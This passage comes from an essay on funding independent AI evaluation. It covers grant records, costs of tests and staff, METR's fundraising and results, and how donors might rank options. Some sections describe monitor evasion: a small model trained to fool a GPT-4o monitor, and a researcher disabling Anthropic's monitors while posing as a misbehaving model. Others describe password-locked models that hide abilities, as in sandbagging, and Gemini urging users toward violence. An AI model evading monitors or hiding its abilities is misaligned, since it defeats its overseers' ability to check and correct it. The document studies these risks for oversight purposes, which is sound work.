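But money can't buy access, because OpenAI and Anthropic decide who comes in, what they see and how long they stay. An evaluator that doubled its staff might still be allowed to send in only the same number of people. A grant for this work is most useful when assessors already have a company's agreement to let them in but lack the staff to use that access well. Donors can also ask assessors to follow Transluce's example and publish what they asked for and what the company refused.

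Some spending supports both pre-release testing and assessments between releases. METR used its ordinary capability benchmarks in the Frontier Risk Report, and the staff who test models before release can also do the later assessments. A donor who is unsure where the danger lies could fund harder tests and skilled people, and let the evaluator use them wherever a company grants access.

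## What past grants for AI evaluation paid for

Donors have funded AI evaluation for several years, and many publish what they gave, to whom and why. They usually write these descriptions when they make the award, before the recipient has produced anything. Finding out what a grant achieved therefore requires looking for the finished test and then for someone who used it.

Most of the traceable grants come from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of the field's history. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of the funder's money, and their foundation, Good Ventures, publishes many of the same grant records.

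### Two calls for better tests

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that would measure how close AI agents were to doing consequential work in the real world. It expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project, over six months to two years. Many tests of agents at the time used text adventures, video games or simple web searches, and their results could leave both sceptics and worried experts unconvinced. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could change minds in either direction. It funded tests of capabilities and excluded tests of jailbreaks and of models' values.

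Open Philanthropy closed its call for proposals to build AI benchmarks in July 2024, after awarding $25 million. It also called for wider research on what AI systems would do in the real world, and closed that call after awarding $2 million. It therefore spent about twelve times as much on building benchmarks as on research that might have shown what high scores lead to.

Six of the benchmark awards, including Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, account for $8.8 million, about a third of the total.

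| Recipient | Sum | Subject of the benchmark | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton University | $863,143 | AI research | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
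| Straumli, a company | $400,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |

Five of the six teams were working on cybersecurity. Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois project, received another $265,000 in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. Paying several teams for similar work can make sense, because nobody knows beforehand which benchmark testers will adopt, and each one soon becomes too easy for new models. But it also raises the cost of each success. If only Stanford's benchmark is ever used in a release check, that result will have cost $7.9 million, the total of the five cybersecurity grants, rather than the $2.9 million granted to Stanford.

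Open Philanthropy's second call offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and was open to academics, nonprofits, companies and individuals. It had three aims: harder benchmarks for catastrophic risks, better evaluation science, and better access for outside testers. A week before the deadline, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in *Evals projects I’d like to see, and a call to apply* that many strong benchmark proposals had arrived, but that plenty of easy opportunities remained in the other two areas.

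Two grants definitely came from this call, both in June 2025. The larger, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, gives Dawn Song's team $3.39 million over three years to test models on every stage of a cyberattack. The other gives $1.92 million over two years for work at Stanford led by Tatsunori Hashimoto. According to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, this work should produce measurements that depend less on factors such as a model's writing style.

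If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they would grow about a thousandfold over the three years of the Berkeley grant. The benchmark will stay useful for that long only if the team keeps adding harder tasks, which the grant gives it time to do.

Good Ventures records a much bigger award that month, $10.9 million over two years, for the OpenMined Foundation to develop secure enclaves for testing frontier models. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a test without showing the questions to the developer or the model's files to the tester. The award fits the call's third aim, but the record doesn't link it to the call, and the sum is more than twice the call's maximum, so it may have come about separately.

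OpenMined had already tried the method in a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how Anthropic provided an openly available model in place of its own, and the testers ran it on a set of biology questions. The pilot showed that the technique can work, but not that a developer would trust it with a model worth billions of dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access in autumn 2026 by inviting them in.

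### Grants to organisations

In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a funding group based at TED whose donors include MacKenzie Scott and the Gates Foundation, funded METR and the research institute RAND and let them choose the tests. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* puts the total at about $38 million for Canary, the two organisations' joint project. About $17 million was for METR's work on what AI agents can do on their own, while RAND's work concentrates on misuse.

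METR published nine reports on particular models in 2025, up from three in 2024. The grant probably helped, but METR had other donors and developers were releasing more models worth testing, so the increase doesn't measure what the grant added.

Open Philanthropy has also paid evaluators' running costs. It gave Apollo Research $2.18 million in May 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research — General Support*. Good Ventures lists another grant of $1.65 million to start TruthfulAI, a group led by Owain Evans that would test models for dangerous capabilities.

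Some of the most useful grants may be very small. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how well a group of experts working together would do on SecureBio's virology test. Models had already beaten most individual virologists on the test, but a serious weapons programme would employ a team. The grant cost about 1% as much as the Berkeley benchmark and could make every past and future score on the test easier to interpret.

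AI companies have put much less into shared funding for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million in total. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that shared over $5 million. For example, SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

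The Meridian Institute, an independent manager, ran the fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists independent testing among the fund's purposes. Nothing suggests that the Forum has favoured lenient testers, but an evaluator seeking a second grant now has to apply to an association of the companies it tests.

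The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, makes smaller grants. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) puts its 2025 giving at $35 million in 89 grants, or about $390,000 each. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the recipients by briefly examining their websites. This method is good enough to separate AI from biosecurity, but it can't show how much money went to a particular test.

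The biggest recent award went to Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks and tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than Coefficient Giving gave it from 2022 to 2025 combined. Coefficient Giving had already given it $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 in July for computing. Only part of this money is for evaluation, and the main grant is too recent to have produced much.

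Epoch AI also earns money from companies. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath. Epoch aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. Some of these tests would exist without any donor, which affects how much difference a grant makes.

### Who used the results before a release

Published links between a grant and a release decision are rare.

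| Work that donors supported | How someone used it | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench and Cybench | British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | None visible |
| Apollo's behaviour tests | Apollo advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic didn't deploy that version |
| METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR judged it below OpenAI's top threshold for self-improvement | None visible |
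| MirrorCode, built by Epoch AI and METR | METR assessed agents inside four companies | Not tied to a release |

Open Philanthropy cites the first row as evidence that its 2023 call worked. LAB-Bench tests skills for biological research, such as designing a protocol or reading a figure. The new Claude matched or beat human experts in two of five LAB-Bench categories, so part of the benchmark was already too easy. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, the hardest of which take people days, but it doesn't test whether a model can discover the rare, valuable software flaws that would matter most in a catastrophic attack. Open Philanthropy adds that testers have used other tasks from the call privately, which may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

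It's also unclear how much the grant for Cybench changed. The Stanford award is the most likely match, although its record doesn't name the benchmark. Good Ventures dates the award to July 2024, and Anthropic released the model in October. Three months is hardly enough time for a team to design, build and validate a difficult benchmark and for governments to then use it, so much of the work probably began before the award. Funders can informally promise money before the official date, and the grant may have paid for later improvements. Still, Cybench might have existed without the $2.9 million.

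Of these grants, the one in the second row came closest to changing a decision. Apollo received its general support a year before Anthropic published the advice, though Anthropic might have made the same decision on its own. The grant supported Apollo as a whole, and in May 2024 no donor could have written a proposal to test a model that didn't exist yet. This is a good argument for flexible funding, though it rests on one case.

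Funders sometimes justify a new grant by citing the recipient's earlier results. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by the charity Founders Pledge, describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused a direct request for the same thing. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That is an impressive result from an outside test, but it came before the grant, which pays for new manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office.

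A $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition pays for a public dashboard. The American government's testing centre had adopted the coalition's format for comparing test results before the grant. Past success is a sensible reason to choose a recipient, but it can't be counted as a result of the new grant.

It is also hard to tell what the Founders Pledge grant to FAR.AI changed, because FAR.AI had other funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for commitments made during 2025, and the Founders Pledge grant is less than 2% of that sum. If the other money was flexible, FAR.AI could have done the European work without the grant by dropping other work, and the grant's true effect would be that the other work went ahead. Founders Pledge argues that evaluators needed money quickly, before the EU's powers took effect in August, which would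 make the grant more valuable than its size suggests.

### METR's request and what followed

METR's case is unusually easy to follow because it published its plans and results. In its report for September to November 2025, METR wrote that each of its three main workstreams (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring) could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether.

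METR promised the first comprehensive assessment of whether the whole frontier industry posed a near-term risk of loss of control. It appears to have succeeded, publishing its Frontier Risk Report on four companies in May 2026. But it began the work in February, and donations made in December in response to its request could hardly have paid for new staff by then, so METR must have started largely with people and money it already had. New donations would matter more for finishing the report and repeating it.

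To measure capabilities, METR planned longer tasks. These weren't ready in June 2026, when METR couldn't measure a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR kept its promise and reported results from the new tasks in November 2026, a year after the request, but several frontier models had come out in the meantime.

The monitoring workstream changed direction more. METR wanted to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, including how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can be than the model it monitors. In its early small-scale experiments, researchers successfully trained a model with 8 billion parameters to fool a monitor based on the far larger GPT-4o.

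METR's progress report for March to June 2026 describes a more practical exercise rather than such a law. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks that monitors with that access would have caught the attack almost immediately, so evasion would be very hard for current models, whose reasoning companies can read. The exercise was probably more useful to Anthropic than a general law, although other companies can't apply it as easily.

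METR also released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, for anyone to use, though this wasn't among the three requests. At least one government unit has used it. METR had hoped to begin tracking unintended model behaviour over time, and by June it had a public chart of incidents.

METR therefore did most of what it had said it would do, and some of the work was better than planned. It is harder to judge what the donations added. METR credits "generous support from donors" for new researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and permanent jobs for some of its contractors, but it doesn't say in the report how much it raised. The results look solid for the money if METR received all $15 million and excellent if it received $5 million, though the smaller sum would also suggest that METR could manage without much of the rest. A donor could settle this by asking METR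 how much it received, when, and what it would have cut without the money.

### Evaluation's share of safety funding

In the first ten months of 2024, Open Philanthropy made $28 million in grants for technical AI safety, according to an outside count of its public database. About $19 million of that (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding evaluation grants, its technical safety funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

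The count relied mostly on grant titles, and Open Philanthropy had not yet published some awards it had approved. The 2023 call also inflated the share, since most of its grants were awarded in 2024. The figure covers one donor in one unusual year and excludes policy work. Even so, it alarmed people who feared that the field would learn exactly when dangerous systems arrived but not how to make them safe. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that clear results could persuade people to invest in safeguards they would otherwise think too expensive.

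No comparable count exists for a later year, and rough estimates vary widely. Of the thirteen AI-risk awards from June 2025 listed first in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, the three to Berkeley, Stanford and OpenMined account for 56% of the $29.2 million total. But these awards came shortly after the second call closed, when one would expect a burst of evaluation grants.

*AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025, including policy and training as well as research. Those three awards and the $8.5 million that Epoch AI received that April come to about 6% of that total. This is a minimum because it leaves out evaluation work inside larger grants. The true share could be several times higher, but it was almost certainly far below 68%.

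*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that public funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and attributes $159 million to the UK AI Security Institute alone, more than six times the whole 2023 call. A donor who wants to fund what governments neglect therefore can't learn much from evaluation's share of philanthropic funding.

### What grant records leave out

A grant that prevents a catastrophe is hard to distinguish from one that achieves nothing. If a benchmark leads a developer to strengthen a filter and no attack follows, the filter may have stopped an attacker, or nobody may have tried. Telling which happened would require counting catastrophes across many releases, and they are too rare for that.

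Grant recipients announce finished benchmarks, but hardly anyone publishes an account of a test that proved too easy, came out too late or found no users. If a donor makes 20 grants, four produce a test that somebody uses, and the donor later mentions two of those four as examples, readers see the same thing they would if all 20 had succeeded. Open Philanthropy named two benchmarks from a $25 million call for proposals. It didn't claim that they were typical, and it published no list of the other grants' results.

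The field is also so small that few people can judge these grants independently. Ajeya Cotra led the 2023 call and now works at METR. She is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began. Open Philanthropy rightly disclosed the marriage on the page for the call, but disclosing it doesn't provide a disinterested reviewer.

Donors could fix part of this cheaply by publishing a few lines on every evaluation grant two years after the award, saying what the recipient finished, who used it, and whether the work would have gone ahead without the money. At one day per grant, reviewing all 226 of Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants from 2025 would take one full-time employee about a year. The reviews would show how often a funded test reaches the people who decide on releases, though not how much harm the grants prevented.

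## What one more grant could buy at the end of 2026

A donor deciding in December 2026 can't wait for reviews of earlier grants. Published budgets show roughly what a given sum would pay for, but not whether the work would change a release. That depends on factors such as whether the company gives testers access and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

### What staff, tests and trials cost

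People are the largest cost. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported in January that AVERI, the institute behind the four assurance levels, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. The full budget is about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI develops standards and argues for audits but doesn't carry them out, so a group that runs large tests might cost more per person.

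METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, half of it on pay, according to its latest accounts in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The paid staff named there earned between $142,000 and $244,000 from METR, and six of them were also paid by a related organisation. METR has grown since then and now lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. At AVERI's rate of $460,000 per person, those 32 people would cost just under $15 million a year, about what METR said its three main workstreams could use in 2026. The match is partly luck, but the rate seems reasonable as a working figure.

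We can use that rate to estimate the cost of work with no published budget. METR placed about two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up research there. That is roughly half a person-year, or about $245,000.

Two other prices in the table depend on assumed rates. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, at an assumed $100 an hour. The laboratory trial with novices is priced at an assumed $5,000 per participant for pay, materials and supervision. The larger trial is about big enough to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the number of novices who finish.

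| Item | Approximate price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve attempts by a model at an existing hard cyber test | $2,000 | Median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy |
| Measuring how well a group of experts does on an existing virology test | $37,000 | Grant to SecureBio |
| Eleven-week assessment inside one company | $245,000 | AVERI's rate |
| Human times for fifty 32-hour tasks | $320,000 | Assumed hourly pay |
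| One person for a year | $460,000 | AVERI's budget |
| New benchmark | $400,000 to $3.4 million | Open Philanthropy's awards |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | $765,000 | Assumed cost per participant |
| Laboratory trial with 640 novices | $3.2 million | Assumed cost per participant |

Government grants for single research projects are near the bottom of this range. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £200,000 per project from a £5 million fund in 2025, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

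A test such as Zero Energy costs very little to run once it exists. A donor who funds a new test mostly pays for people's time to design it, check it and measure how well humans do on it.

### What three sizes of grant could pay for

**$50,000** pays for less than six weeks of one person's time at AVERI's rate, so it is most useful when it adds to existing work. The grant to SecureBio for its virology test is a good model. $50,000 could also pay for about 300 more attempts at Zero Energy, perhaps with different prompts and tools.

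The grant could also fund a prize for beating a model's best recorded score on a dangerous task. *Evals projects I’d like to see*, the Open Philanthropy staff member's list from spring 2025, includes this idea as a way to get more realistic upper limits on what models can do. If outsiders win the prize easily, the original testers missed something. Reviewing about two dozen old evaluation grants, at a day each, would cost roughly as much as the prize.

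**$500,000** pays for one person for 13 months, or for two assessments like METR's at Anthropic if companies allow them. It could instead cover the fifty human baselines, with $180,000 left to run the models and check their work.

A grant of this size would suit research on elicitation, and the same list describes an experiment with "password-locked" models. Researchers train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and testers who don't know the password try to bring the ability out. Since the researchers know what the model can do, they can measure how much the testers missed, which is impossible with an ordinary model. If the model solves 80% of tasks with the password and 20% without it, and the testers get it to 65%, they have recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability. A series of such experiments could show which methods work and which abilities stay hidden.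 But a password is a simpler kind of concealment than anything a model might learn by itself, so good results would not prove that testers can defeat real sandbagging.

A reader of the list proposed another experiment, in which researchers take an old model and apply each improvement in prompts and tools discovered since its release. This would show how much a model's abilities can grow after testing, which would help anyone decide how large a safety margin to leave or when to test a model again.

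**$5 million** pays for a team of five for two years, with a little left over, or for one of METR's three workstreams for a year. It could instead pay for a trial with 640 novices and leave $1.8 million to test trained biologists, enough for about 360 at the same assumed cost per person. The biologists' results could answer the question about skilled people that the 2025 trial left open.

At the same prices, $5 million would also pay for twenty assessments like the one at Anthropic, but the small number of frontier developers are likely to allow far fewer.

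### Whether METR lacks money or people

In 2026, Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, wrote publicly that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development (reproduced in Haggstrom, 2026, *The situation we are in*). METR was struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, keep ahead of new abilities, and read and answer all of the developers' safety claims. It also couldn't run every assessment that companies and governments requested, while it was still developing the science those assessments need.

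Barnes leads METR, which would receive the money, so it is fair to allow for some self-interest. But if companies and governments really are requesting more assessments than METR can carry out, then METR already has offers of access that it lacks the staff to use, and more capacity would let METR, at least, do more checks.

In its post *FYI: METR is actively fundraising!*, METR called hiring excellent researchers and engineers its "central constraint". Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, and METR wants people who can judge those details. Those people can earn far more working for the developers. METR says that fundraising limits its recruiting "to some degree".

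The accounts fit that description. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, leaving a surplus of $5.4 million. The Audacious Project made its large award in October of that year, and some of the surplus was probably meant for later years. The surplus is therefore weak evidence that money wasn't the tightest limit in 2024, and we can infer little from it about 2026.

A shortage of people also makes each new hire cost more than the current average per employee. Suppose an evaluator with 25 technical staff can attract five more only by offering $100,000 a year above its present pay, and has to give everyone the same rise. The five recruits cost $560,000 each, or $2.8 million, and the rise for existing staff adds $2.5 million. That is $5.3 million for five extra people, or over $1 million each. The rise might still be worthwhile if it stops some of the 25 from leaving, but a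 donor who divides a grant by the current average of $460,000 will overestimate how many people it can add.

Higher pay isn't the only way to recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has drawn strong technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, told Fortune that audit teams could combine people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company, a safety nonprofit and a university, so no one person needs every skill. Such teams might be better at checking a company's procedures than at judging whether a model is concealing an ability.

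### What more money can't get

The UK institute, AISI, shows that a well-funded evaluator can still lose access to models. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to large computing resources, but no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute lost its early access for 17 days. A bigger budget wouldn't have shortened that gap, which was longer than the time METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

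The American centre has a different mix of problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre is clearly short of money, but outsiders would learn no more than they do now if its budget rose to $100 million and it still published nothing.

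Even if testers have money, staff and access, their findings may not oblige anyone to act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Extra money for evaluators would directly help with perhaps three of them: defining acceptable risk, verifying companies' claims independently, and producing evidence of safety before release. Most of the others, such as a right of access, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release, need legislation.

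A better-funded team can prepare its tests in advance, run them in parallel and keep people free for when a model arrives, which lets it get more done before release. But no grant could have lengthened the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, and extra staff can't fully make up for so little time, because some follow-up experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

| Organisation | Money | What seems to limit it most |
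|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | Skilled staff, and money from donors it can accept |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | No legal right to test models or to have its findings followed |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Leadership, freedom to publish, and money |
| AVERI | $13 million planned over two years | Companies' willingness to accept demanding audits |

The last column is a judgement based on public evidence, and the organisations might disagree with it. It suggests that Barnes's description is right for METR but fits the field as a whole less well. A donor can relieve METR's shortage of staff, but changing the legal limits on the British institute is up to Parliament.

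### What governments and companies already pay for

In October, the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its annual budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A further £100 million will go to a new laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the laboratory up to £200 million in model credits.

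Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a US bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the federal AI security centre from 2027 to 2032. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an attempt to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

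AI companies spend mostly on their own tests. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards automatically. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the computing alone was worth $1.75 million, more than most of the benchmark grants donors have made. Companies also pay for some shared research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the British institute's Alignment Project at over £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Customers may soon pay for a lot of testing too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the world market in checking AI systems will reach up to $276 billion by 2030. But most customers will want to know whether a product works reliably, and few will pay to find out whether an unreleased model could deceive its developer's staff.

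A grant for testing ordinary jailbreaks will therefore probably displace more of other people's money than a grant for assessments inside companies. The displaced money still counts toward a grant's effect, because it goes somewhere else. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $1 million, and another funder would otherwise have covered $600,000 of it, so the evaluator gains only $400,000. If the other funder spends its $600,000 on work half as valuable per dollar, the gift achieves as much as giving the evaluator an extra $700,000. If the other funder spends it on something useless, the figure is $400,000.

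The other funder in this field is often Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 it reorganised into separate funds that outside donors can join, including one for AI safety (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Its biggest recent award in this area, to Epoch AI, was general support rather than payment for a particular test. A donor who shares its judgement can join the AI safety fund and avoid duplicating its work. A donor who gives separately will add most by supporting work that Coefficient Giving has turned down or can't easily fund, and can easily ask applicants whether their work fits that description.

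### Anthropic's flotation and the donors METR turns away

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 greatly increased the money available to AI philanthropy. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees have also become rich, though they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

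Much of this money will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But 1% of the co-founders' pledge alone would cover METR's $15 million request for about 75 years. If evaluators could take this money freely, another donor's gift of $500,000 would soon hardly matter.

METR can't take the grant, because its *Why donate?* states that it does not accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. In its earlier fundraising post, METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR says it relies on independent donors because it needs to be accurate and trusted.

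The flotation makes the case for the stricter rule clear. Suppose an evaluator got $5 million a year from Anthropic employees, who paid in shares. If it published a damaging report and the share price fell by 10%, the same number of shares would bring in $500,000 less, roughly the cost of one member of staff. The evaluator's managers would notice that even if nobody threatened them. METR has some such ties, since companies give it a lot of free model use, but it could manage with less of that more easily than it could manage without money for salaries.

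AVERI, by contrast, accepts gifts from current and former employees below executive level. This is easier to defend because AVERI doesn't conduct audits, although it does help decide what a good audit is.

METR's rule makes it a relatively better place to give for donors with no ties to an AI company. Anthropic's staff can use their new wealth to fund alignment research, biosecurity and most other safety work, so an unconnected donor adds less there than before, but that money doesn't directly displace gifts to METR. It makes sense for the two kinds of donor to specialise. They shouldn't arrange a swap, in which an employee funds someone's favourite alignment project and that person gives the same amount to METR, because the employee would come close to directing the gift.

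Pooled funds are a harder case. Most Anthropic employees would rather give through a fund manager they trust than choose charities themselves, according to *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. METR receives money from pooled funds. If a manager chooses METR independently, the employee hasn't directed the gift. But if the fund depends mostly on Anthropic shares, part of the conflict of interest would return. A fund could avoid this by keeping employees' contributions in a separate account.

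Most of the new money won't arrive before spring 2027, and charities will need time to apply for it. METR's latest estimate of the doubling rate implies that time horizons roughly triple in six months. An independent gift that lets an evaluator hire in January rather than July could therefore be worth more than a larger gift later, if the evaluator has someone to hire.

### Published judgements about value for money

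Grantmakers and critics have ranked the options without estimating what each would cost for the risk it reduces. *Evals projects I'd like to see*, which gives personal views, ranks secure access for outside testers as the most exciting option, followed by the science of evaluation. That ranking assumes that companies will tighten security and so make independent testing harder.

A commenter on METR's fundraising post admired its work but thought it probably wasn't the best choice for individual donors in the effective altruism movement. The commenter argued that METR had shown with the Audacious Project that it could attract donors who would otherwise spend their money less well. Small donors could instead support American nonprofits that are free to lobby, because many grantmakers fund only or mainly ordinary charities. The argument about attracting other donors is weaker now that METR doesn't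 accept donations from employees of AI companies. The point about lobbying still holds, especially since the British institute's main limit is legal.

Haggstrom draws an even stronger conclusion from Barnes's statement, calling for legislation and binding international agreements, and has no confidence that company leaders will slow down if merely asked. Barnes's description of the companies also supports other kinds of safety work. If models regularly go against what users intend, and security probably isn't good enough to keep adversaries from stealing dangerous models, developers already have plenty of known problems to fix, and another measurement may add little.

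That is a good argument against tests that confirm what everyone knows, but a weaker one against paying outsiders to check whether the fixes work. A donor usually can't improve a company's security with a grant, but can pay someone to report on it. Donors can support alignment research more easily, but it also has funders whose money METR can't accept, including OpenAI.

None of these judgements comes with a figure, so a donor has to calculate what a grant is worth. In the earlier numerical example for the theoretical argument, a grant lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people by 30 in a million, saving 300 lives on average. If the donor could save a life elsewhere for an assumed $5,000, that grant would be worth up to $1.5 million. To be worth making on the same assumption, a $5 million grant would have to lower the chance by 100 in a million, and a $50,000 grant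 by one in a million.

The estimate of 30 in a million comes from multiplying five guesses. Halving all five would make the result 32 times smaller and the grant worth $47,000, while doubling them would make it worth $48 million. These figures also ignore false reassurance and give no weight to future generations. Counting future generations could make preventing extinction far more valuable. Such a calculation is good enough to identify a plainly bad grant, but not to choose between METR and a good alignment laboratory.

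### How the kinds of grant compare

Grants within the field are easier to compare, because a donor can ask which of them would ease a constraint that evaluators face. Based on evidence from the end of 2026, the grants would rank roughly as follows.

| Rank | Kind of grant | Limit it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff at evaluators that already have access | Too few skilled people | Recruits are scarce and expensive |
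| 2 | Standards for access, reporting and action | Nobody has to admit testers or listen to them | Needs lawmakers, insurers or companies to adopt them |
| 3 | Evaluation science | Little time, and abilities that testers miss | Testers have to use the results |
| 4 | Secure access technology | Companies' fear of leaks | Doesn't oblige anyone to allow a test |
| 5 | New capability benchmarks | Tests that have become too easy | Crowded in hacking, and soon out of date |

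**Staff** are the first priority because METR apparently has more requests than it can handle, and because people can move to whatever model or incident matters that month. The money should be flexible and come from a donor METR can accept. Before giving, the donor should find out whether the evaluator has candidates in mind. If it doesn't, the grant may only raise the pay of people who would have stayed anyway.

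**Standards** cost little and address limits that other spending can't. About $930,000 would pay two people for a year to work out what information an evaluator needs to reach each kind of conclusion. *Evals projects I’d like to see* says the field doesn't yet know how to ask companies for this information. The two could also write rules on what testers must report, such as the tools, time and computing power behind each score. The work would be timely because the Commons committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, during its presidency of the G20. Standards rank below staff because they may never be used.

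**Evaluation science**, such as the password experiments, would be useful to companies, governments and nonprofits. A faster way to bring out a model's abilities would help teams that get only three days to test it. This work might also help developers build stronger models. The list's author would be surprised if outsiders' work on elicitation sped up progress significantly, but could imagine keeping the methods private.

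**Secure access technology** would have ranked higher in early 2025. Since then, OpenMined has received its large grant, and the two leading developers have given outsiders access without waiting for sealed chips. The British institute lost its access because of a political request, which sealed chips could not have prevented. The technology would become more valuable if companies tightened security so much that ordinary visits stopped, or if rival governments wanted to inspect each other's models.

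**New benchmarks** rank last on average, even though Barnes says METR can't build them fast enough. That is largely because METR lacks people to build them, which a grant for staff would address directly. Hacking tests in particular already have plenty of funding. A few kinds of test should rank much higher, such as laboratory trials with trained biologists and tests of research judgement. These are slow and expensive and give companies little to advertise, so they are unlikely to happen without a donor.
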